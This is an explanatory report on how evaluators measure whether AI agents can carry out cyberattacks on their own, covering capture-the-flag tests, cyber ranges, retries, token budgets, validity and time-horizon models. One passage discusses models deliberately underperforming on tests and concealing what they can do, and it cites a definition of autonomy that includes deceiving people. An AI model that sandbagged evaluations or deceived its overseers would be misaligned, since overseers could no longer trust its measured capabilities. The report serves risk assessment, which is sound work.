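# From Well-Specified Tasks to Open-Ended Operations: Measuring Whether AI Agents Can Cause Harm on Their Own

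## What is measured and how the tests work

An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and works toward it in a loop, issuing a command or calling a tool, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. "Autonomous harm capability" means what such an agent could do to cause serious damage with little or no human direction. The term covers only ability, not whether anyone would use the agent that way or whether a commercial product's safeguards would stop them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model has become dangerous, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can test for that directly, so evaluators test whether an agent can do the things that such an attack would require.

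### A puzzle and an intrusion

Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks, which have a stated goal, a known solution, a prepared environment and a clear test of success. The standard example in security is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a puzzle that human hackers also play for sport. The evaluator gives the agent the address of one server and tells it that the server hides a string of characters, called the flag. The puzzle's author built a flaw into the server that leads to the flag. Little else runs on the machine to distract the agent, nobody watches the logs, and the evaluator restarts the server if the agent breaks something. A script checks whether the string the agent submits matches the flag.

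Now suppose an agent is told to obtain the designs of an unreleased product from some manufacturer, without being given a target address. It has to pick a company, work out which of its systems face the internet, and look for weaknesses in systems that may have none. If it gets into a junior employee's mail account, whether that counts as progress depends on what the account can reach, and no message will confirm it. The agent then explores the network without documentation and may find a folder of drawings, which could show the right product or last year's. If an administrator resets the password halfway through, the agent can't be sure whether the reset was routine or a response to an alarm it tripped.

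This is an open-ended operation, in which the agent must find targets, choose subgoals, judge its own progress and cope with an environment that nobody prepared for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body of the large AI developers, describes the same gap as a limit of CTFs, because the evaluator tells the model exactly what to pursue, while a real attacker works under ambiguity. But the intrusion isn't harder in every respect. Unlike in the puzzle, the agent can move on to another manufacturer if the first is well defended, and a human partner can step in when it gets stuck.

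### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators test a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The tools are mostly a command line and standard security programs. Scaffolds differ a good deal. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent alone, then with helper agents working in isolation, then with a team of agents that shared a communication channel, and used the team in its most demanding networks.

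Each attempt may be limited by time, number of steps, or a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed 60 minutes on one set of networks and set no hard limit on others. The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so a single run is weak evidence. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) plotted success on *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a test suite from Fudan University, against the number of steps allowed and showed the spread between the best and worst of three independent runs.

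A score means little without the number of tries it allows. "Pass@1" is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single try, while "pass@k" counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20% chance per try has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and 89% in ten. Which of these figures matters depends on whether the attacker could keep trying after nine failures and whether a failure would alert the victim.

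Scoring is usually automatic. If a network contains flags, a program counts the ones the agent found. In networks without flags, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines over which the agent had gained full administrative control. Liu and colleagues use software that checks any success the agent claims against evidence from the running system and resets the environment between runs.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tries to test models with the kind of scaffolding and computing that others will probably use, but it concedes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing it. Developers follow no common standard for elicitation, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason their results are hard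 to compare. Safeguards make comparison harder still. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find its full ability, then again afterwards and once more close to release. A score from a model with its safeguards off describes what someone could use after stealing the model or getting round its protections, not what an ordinary customer can do.

### The stages of an intrusion and the tests that cover them

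Security professionals think of an intrusion as a chain of stages. The attacker chooses a target, studies it from outside (reconnaissance), gets a first foothold (initial access), looks around inside, gains more privileges, moves to other machines (lateral movement), and finally carries out the attack's purpose, such as copying, encrypting or destroying data. Attackers try to avoid notice throughout, and they often have to go back a stage.

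Liu and colleagues use a shorter chain taken from penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's systems at the client's request. The chain starts with reconnaissance and ends with a written report. A penetration tester doesn't choose a victim, because the client is the target, and doesn't have to turn access into money or lasting damage, so tests built on this chain leave out both steps.

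| Kind of test | What the agent starts with | Stages it covers | How evaluators judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenge | One prepared server, program or file | Usually a fragment of initial access | The flag matches |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Real software, often with a description of the flaw | The technical core of initial access | The flaw triggers, or the exploit works |
| Cyber range | An entry point to a simulated network, and objectives | Mostly the stages after the foothold, sometimes the foothold too | Flags, steps completed or machines controlled |
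| Live network | Permission, and a boundary not to cross | Reconnaissance onwards, among real users and defences | Experts review what the agent found |

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are the least realistic of the tests. Some are cryptographic puzzles that don't correspond to any particular stage of an intrusion. But CTFs are cheap to run and easy to grade, and evaluators relied on them for years, until the leading models began to solve nearly all of the older public sets.

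Reproduction tests use real software with a known flaw instead of an invented server. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw or, in harder versions, an exploit that does something useful to an attacker. A more demanding test has the agent look for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Both kinds of test target a piece of software rather than an organisation. Liu and colleagues point out that reproduction tests don't cover techniques such as lateral movement.

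A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the best-known example in AI testing, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Ranges differ in how much of the early work they leave to the agent. At the least informative level of the Fudan suite, the agent gets only a web address or the network address of an entry point. At higher levels, it also learns where the flaws are or how the network is connected.

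Most ranges still resemble puzzles. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that in a conventional range, vulnerable machines "sit idle" and nothing changes except in response to the attacker. They added AI defenders that closed holes and hunted for the intruder during the attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had its security reviewed and deliberately planted no way in. Two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, got through it anyway. Zero Energy has no known solution, but it keeps the other three features of a well-specified task: a goal, a prepared environment and a test of success.

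Tests on live networks also do without a prepared environment. For instance, researchers have run an agent called ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Such tests are rare because the network's owner has to accept the risk of an outage, and experts must spend time judging the findings without an answer key. Even in these tests, the agent doesn't choose its target, and no standard kind of test covers that stage.

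### Degrees of autonomy

How far an attack gets is separate from how much of it the AI did. The AI may assist a human attacker by explaining things and writing code. It may run parts of the attack while a person picks the target, joins the parts and makes the larger decisions. Or it may run the whole attack. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' danger thresholds mostly concern two risks: significant help to people with little expertise, and attacks that run end to end without human intervention. Evidence on the first comes largely from controlled trials, in which some participants work with an AI and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Evidence on the second comes from agents working alone.

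A test with no human in the loop can still be evidence of only partial autonomy. If an agent takes over a simulated network using an entry point and objectives that evaluators supplied, it has carried out only part of an attack alone. In a real attack, a human accomplice or another program would have had to provide these.

The ability closest to running an open-ended operation is what OpenAI calls "Long-range Autonomy". A model with this ability could carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction, and deceive people if necessary. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats this ability as a subject for research and does not yet set a threshold for it, because the company considered its account of the threat too immature.

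### What the scores decide

Companies compare test results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cyber if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Such a model needs robust safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. A model reaches Google's cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", a definition that doesn't mention any task. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds", based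 on test results and expert opinion, that prompt a closer look.

Test scores have influenced decisions at OpenAI. In December 2025 the company said it would plan as though each new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It cited CTF scores that had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In August 2026, after new evaluations of a model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical and paused internal work with the model that did not meet tighter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had decided that Astra had reached Critical. It released the model two days after announcing this, with stronger protections and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

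OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the grounds for that decision. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra clearly beat its predecessor on it. Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. This is strong evidence for the first of the two Critical conditions. None of the published examples shows the second, an entire operation that starts from only a goal. Either condition suffices under the framework, so the Critical designation stands, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI showed both.

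Governments use such results too. AISI tests models itself, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Turning a set of scores into a verdict is still largely a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single evaluation and admits that the right combination of evidence remains unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

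### Why cyberattack and software dominate the evidence

Agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks is unusually easy to test. Everything the agent needs to act on is inside a computer, evaluators can copy a network and reset it after each run, a script can often check the result, and a properly isolated test harms nobody. An agent that set out to build a biological weapon would need a laboratory and people to work in it, so evaluators instead test a model's knowledge or the help it gives to humans. Ease of measurement also affects which risks companies follow most closely. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before adding it to its framework's "Tracked Categories". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields that include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable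 to assess".

Software engineering tasks share these advantages and have others. Evaluators can pay professionals to do the same tasks and time them, and they can ask the people who maintain a program whether they would accept the agent's work. The skills overlap with those of an attacker, who also has to read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why something failed. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for an agent to fix, under cyber, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited it. But software tasks have no opponent, so they are better evidence about long tasks and the quality of the result than about stealth or coping with someone who changes the defenses.

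## Why a test score can be too high or too low

Evaluators use scores on puzzles and simulated networks as evidence about attacks they can't stage. Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which no instrument measures directly, and AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' terms to describe it.

### What a score is evidence of

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with the outcome the tester cares about. An employer who uses a block-arranging test to predict job performance can hire some of the applicants and see whether the high scorers work better. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this predictive validity. Evaluators can't run this check on tests of whether AI agents can cause harm on their own, because they would have to let agents attack real victims and measure the damage.

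Cronbach and Meehl argue that when no adequate outcome is available, the tester has to ask what accounts for differences in test performance. This is the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If one agent outscores another on CTFs, it may be better at finding flaws, which is the skill the test is meant to measure, or it may have seen the puzzles during training, in which case its score is partly a measure of memory.

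External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguished it from internal validity, which is whether the experimenter's change caused the observed difference. They warned that features of an experiment that strengthen one often weaken the other. For example, an isolated network that resets after every run makes it easy to attribute a difference in scores to the agents, but isolation also removes the employees and administrators a real intruder would have to deal with.

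Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. A result from a cyber range might justify the claim "this agent can take over a small network that nobody watches" but not "this agent can rob a bank". Scores can be too high because of what Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. They can be too low because of "construct-irrelevant difficulty", as when a poor reader fails a history test because its questions are long. A test can also leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as existing cyber tests leave out the choice of a victim.

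AISI ran into the second error in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and didn't finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that this failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a newer version of the model later completed both of AISI's ranges.

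A score can depend as much on the definition of success as on the setting. Balassone and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, ran contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The defenders succeeded in patching their systems 54.3% of the time, while the attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared when a patch counted as a success only if it also met operational constraints.

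Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, think that AI researchers tend to go from a broad concept to a test without first defining what the concept covers. Defining harm capability would mean stating which attack, against whom, and with what resources. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their review stops at 2024 and covers language models generally, so it's evidence about the field's habits, not about the newest cyber ranges.

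*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the old requirement that tests of the same ability should agree with one another. This common check is of limited use here. Scores on ten sets of CTFs could agree closely and all be too high, because every CTF gives the agent a named target and confirmation that the flag is correct.

### The differences and their directions

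| In the test | In an open-ended operation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | The target may have no usable flaw | Too high |
| The evaluator names the target | The attacker has to find one worth attacking | Too high |
| A program confirms success at once | The attacker has to judge progress | Too high |
| Nobody defends | Defenders patch, block and investigate | Too high |
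| Mistakes cost nothing | A mistake can end the operation | Too high |
| Tokens or steps run out | The attacker can keep paying | Too low |
| The scaffold is simple | The attacker can spend months tuning one | Too low |
| The model refuses or holds back | The attacker may have got round its safeguards | Too low |
| One fixed target must fall | Any of many targets may do | Too low |
| No human may help | An accomplice can supply a missing step | Too low |

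Each direction applies when everything else stays the same. Researchers have measured the size of only some of these effects, and mostly one at a time.

### Conditions that raise scores

An agent has reason to keep trying when it knows a puzzle has a solution, and the puzzle's author may also have left clues. *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 400-point challenge that the team's agent solved in under seven minutes. The challenge text mentioned "string theory", and the agent took this as a hint to search the file's text strings, where it found the flag. Using such hints is fair in a contest, for people as well as agents, but a company's server doesn't come with any. The researchers work for a firm that develops security agents, and they report a first place among 155 AI teams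 in one contest. Even so, they write that a system trained to capture flags may prove brittle against unfamiliar systems or defenders who adapt.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how immediate confirmation affects scores, though not on cyber tasks. They let six models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition a program reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it reported only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with confirmation and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Three other benchmarks showed no significant difference.

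The researchers scored even the runs without confirmation generously, giving credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On a set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In all the AISI cyber results in the same study, the model learned at once whether it had succeeded. This probably inflates the results more at some stages than at others. An intruder who gains control of a machine usually knows it immediately, even outside a test, but one who copies a folder of drawings may never learn whether they were the right ones.

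AISI reports that the ranges in its Mythos tests had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the tests didn't penalize the model for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to their ranges, attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the network. In two of the simulated networks, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none. Some of those defenders had full administrative access to every machine and did nothing but defend, which few companies could match. The results therefore show that defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success, but not how much a typical company's defenders would reduce it.

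Tests that don't penalize mistakes or include defenders also make repeated tries look more useful than they may be. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. That's a reasonable way to find out what a model can eventually do, but on a monitored network a few dozen wrong guesses could prompt an investigation. Short tasks also give errors less chance to accumulate than a long attack would.

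### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This requires many tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, features that most evaluation tasks generally share.

Some of what a model learns this way is general, such as how to find out why a program crashed. Some of it may apply only to tasks of this type, such as expecting that a solution exists, working out what the checker will accept, or stopping once the check passes. Both kinds of learning raise a test score, but only the first helps much when nobody has stated the goal. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, has studied how long a task they can complete. In January 2026, one of the main researchers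 on that work argued that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment, so gradable tasks will overstate real-world performance at least somewhat unless they are more realistic than the AI laboratories' own training environments. METR hasn't found it easy to build such tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some indirect support. On three of its four measures, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. The fourth showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can grade WeirdML too, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such a restricted set-up. It also had only about a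 year of earlier data for comparison, so it could have missed a change.

This argument applies to some parts of a cyberattack more than others. Exploiting a flaw gives clear feedback in real attacks as well as in tests, so skill gained in training should transfer fairly well. Choosing a victim, staying unnoticed and recognising valuable information are harder to grade, so a high CTF score is weaker evidence of skill at them.

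### Conditions that lower scores

Token caps are the best-measured reason a score can be too low. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) reports that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the run ended early. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimated how long a task, in human time, the leading models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI gave the longest task in that suite as 12 hours. Even so, the lower cap, meant to keep testing affordable, clearly hid a good deal of the models' ability.

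Attackers have little reason to keep to such a cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports a joint study with Irregular, a security company, in which runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after between 10 and 50 million tokens.

Better elicitation can raise performance without more tokens. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who found that an adversary could improve an agent's ability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. Google concedes that some outsiders may put in more effort than a developer's testers, and they could therefore get more out of a model even on the same budget.

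Refusal lowers scores for a different reason. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so an evaluator who counts a refusal as a failure is measuring willingness along with ability. AISI tries to avoid this. In July 2026, it ran cyber tests with the developers' safety classifiers (filters that detect and block misuse) switched off, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* (2026). A model trained to refuse may still do so without these filters. An outright refusal is easy to spot, but an agent that stops early and reports that it found nothing looks much like one that couldn't do the task. If the claim is only about what ordinary customers can do with the model, though, refusals belong in the score.

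A model might also underperform on purpose. Campbell and Stanley listed a similar problem with human subjects, who may behave differently because they know they're in an experiment. To underperform strategically, a model would have to recognise the test and conceal what it can do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of 19 studies on these and related traits. It judged strategic deception "weakly plausible" and situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength of the evidence, not a probability, and the studies cover models only up to mid-2025. Possible deliberate underperformance is a reason for some caution about low scores from newer models, but these studies don't show that it has distorted any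 cyber result.

Most tests also forbid human help. An agent that completes nine stages of an attack but not the tenth fails on any measure that requires completion, even though an accomplice might supply the missing step in a few minutes. METR's task suite has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a person, so we can't tell from its results how much occasional advice would help.

### One target or two hundred

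A test requires the agent to break into one particular network, but many criminals don't mind whose network they break into. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of success against any one target, and the attempts are independent. The formula for repeated tries then applies, with targets in place of tries. After 35 targets, at least one success is more likely than not. Across 200 targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.02 = 4.

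An evaluator could easily miss such an agent. AISI often runs a model ten times on a range. An agent with a 2% success rate would fail all ten attempts 82% of the time, and its reported completion rate would be zero. The failures would not cost an attacker much. At $10 an attempt, 200 attempts would cost $2,000 and succeed four times on average, which is $500 per success. The $10 figure is AISI's price for a narrow task. A whole intrusion would cost more, but probably not enough to deter someone who expects a ransom.

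But the calculation holds only if 2% is the agent's average chance of success against the targets the attacker will actually face. If the 2% comes from an undefended range and the true figure against working companies is a hundred times lower, 200 targets give only a 4% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs 20,000 targets to get back to 98%. But an attacker who can recognise poorly defended companies from outside will do better than the average.

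Independence is a strong assumption too, because companies buy the same security products and hire the same firms to watch their networks. Suppose the 200 targets fall into ten groups of 20, with defences so similar within each group that the agent's method works on all of them or none. The attacker then has ten independent chances instead of 200. Early failures may also warn the remaining targets, which can block the attack if one victim's security team identifies it and shares what it found. The table shows both effects, with a 2% chance of success per target throughout. For the warnings, it assumes that the agent attacks one target at a time and that a warning stops the campaign completely.

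| Situation, with 200 targets | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent targets | 98% | 4 |
| Ten groups with shared defences | 18% | 4 |
| All targets share the same defences | 2% | 4 |
| Each failure has a 1% chance of warning all the rest | 67% | 1.8 |
| Each failure has a 5% chance of warning all the rest | 29% | 0.4 |

If all 200 targets have the same defences, the expected number of break-ins is still four, but the attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into all 200 and otherwise breaks into none. That's a poor prospect for a thief who needs one payment, but it may be worse for society, since four break-ins at small firms fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm and 200 at once might come closer. Warnings reduce the number of break-ins in both cases, but they take time to spread. An attacker who runs 200 copies of an agent simultaneously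 may finish before the first warning goes out.

Uuk and colleagues found that none of their 19 studies had high external validity, and they think this may lead evaluators to underestimate real-world risk. METR's author expects gradable tasks to overstate real-world performance. Both can be right, because an agent that performs worse outside the test can still do more damage than evaluators expect if it has enough targets. A score from an undefended range is likely to be too high for judging a threat to one well-defended organisation, such as a particular bank. But if the threat is extortion of whichever small company turns out to be weak, a few capped attempts on one network may well produce a score that is too low.

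The developers' thresholds differ in the same way. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so success on an undefended range is weak evidence that a model has reached it. Google's cyber level depends on added expected harm, so an evaluator has to estimate both how many targets an attacker could try and how often the agent succeeds against one.

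## Long operations and recovery from error

A break-in can take dozens of actions in sequence, so an agent that performs each action well may still fail most of the time. Success depends on how reliable each step is, and often more on what the agent does after a step goes wrong.

### A chain of steps

Suppose an attack has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attack. The attack then succeeds with probability p^n. An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. Under these assumptions, an agent with a 95% success rate per step would complete an attack of that length about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

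Now suppose the agent notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each one once, again with a 95% chance of success. The success rate per step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the agent finishes all 32 steps 0.988^32 of the time, or 68%. If the failure rate were halved instead, with no recovery, the agent would finish 44% of the time.

| Agent | Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
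|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 95% | 19% |
| No recovery, half as many failures | 97.5% | 44% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries once | 98.8% | 68% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries without limit | 99.0% | 72% |
| Notices every failure, retries once | 99.75% | 92% |

Unlimited retries add only four percentage points over a single retry, because most of the remaining failures are ones the agent never noticed. Tests usually give clearer feedback than real intrusions, so an agent could recover very well in a test and much less well in an open-ended operation.

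The calculation treats all steps as equally hard, which they rarely are. If 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the chain succeeds about 15% of the time. Retrying the hard step may not help, since an agent that lacks the skill for it will probably fail again. If a human accomplice did that step, the chain would succeed about 73% of the time.

### The half-life model

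Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's results. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task.

If the agent gets through each minute with probability p, it completes a task of length t with probability S(t) = p^t. At the 50% horizon, h, this probability is one half, so p = 2^(−1/h) and

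S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In this model, the horizon works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

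The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the estimates were.

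Later models fit the prediction less well. The table compares the prediction with METR's published horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Published 80% horizon | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
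| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes | 0.18 |

All six published values fall short of the prediction. The prediction still lies inside METR's 95% interval for four of the models, and falls outside it by only a minute for GPT-5.4. The six results also aren't independent, because METR used the same tasks for every model. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, had already found a shortfall, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

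Part of the gap may come from METR's curve fitting. METR (2026) found that a model's occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, its ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.30, close to Ord's prediction. METR also has a tentative correction for a separate problem, errors in the human times, which would raise the ratio only to about 0.17. The size of the mismatch is therefore quite uncertain, although its direction is consistent across models.

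### Why the prediction fails

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but over the whole set it has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 43 minutes, very close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent often fails hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the easy tasks keep its success rate up at longer lengths. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

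METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence that half-lives differ between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same half-life, six runs of a task in this range would all end the same way at most about 7% of the time.

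The choice of tasks also affects the ratio for a single model. Wikipedia's *METR* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 and 15 minutes on METR's original suite, a ratio of 0.27, and at 60 and 10 minutes on the enlarged one, a ratio of 0.17. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

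Hamilton (2026) offered another explanation, that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. He fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. One of the curve's parameters equals 1 if risk is constant and is lower if risk falls over time. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, which Hamilton took as a sign that people correct their errors better. Ord was persuaded by the analysis and gave up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

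That conclusion went further than the data allow. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever METR's curve gives a ratio of one quarter or less, a mixture of tasks with constant risk could have produced the curve. All six models in the table meet this condition. Below one quarter, the curve is also compatible with risk that falls or rises during a task. The mismatch is therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but it can't show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

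If the risk of failure is constant within each task, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, then completing one task four times in a row should be as difficult as completing a task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes would then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites work by Merlet Echavarría that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Four runs of one task are thus easier than a single task four times as long, either because risk rises during a task or because long tasks are harder from the start. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's newer data, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern, but none did so clearly when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. These results weakly support the idea that risk rises during a task and don't support the idea that it falls.

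For an attacker, the differences between tasks matter more than the shape of the curve. If an agent always fails against some networks and always succeeds against others, the attacker gains little by retrying the same network but may gain a lot by trying a different one.

### Experiments on long execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate carrying out a long task from working out how to do it by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. They point out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. By the chain formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

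They also found that models make more mistakes when the text in front of them contains their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. This undermines the assumption that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. In the 32-step example, if a retry worked only half the time instead of 95% of the time, the agent would finish 38% of chains instead of 68%. Letting models reason before they answer reduced the effect. Leading models now generally reason first, so the effect is probably smaller for them.

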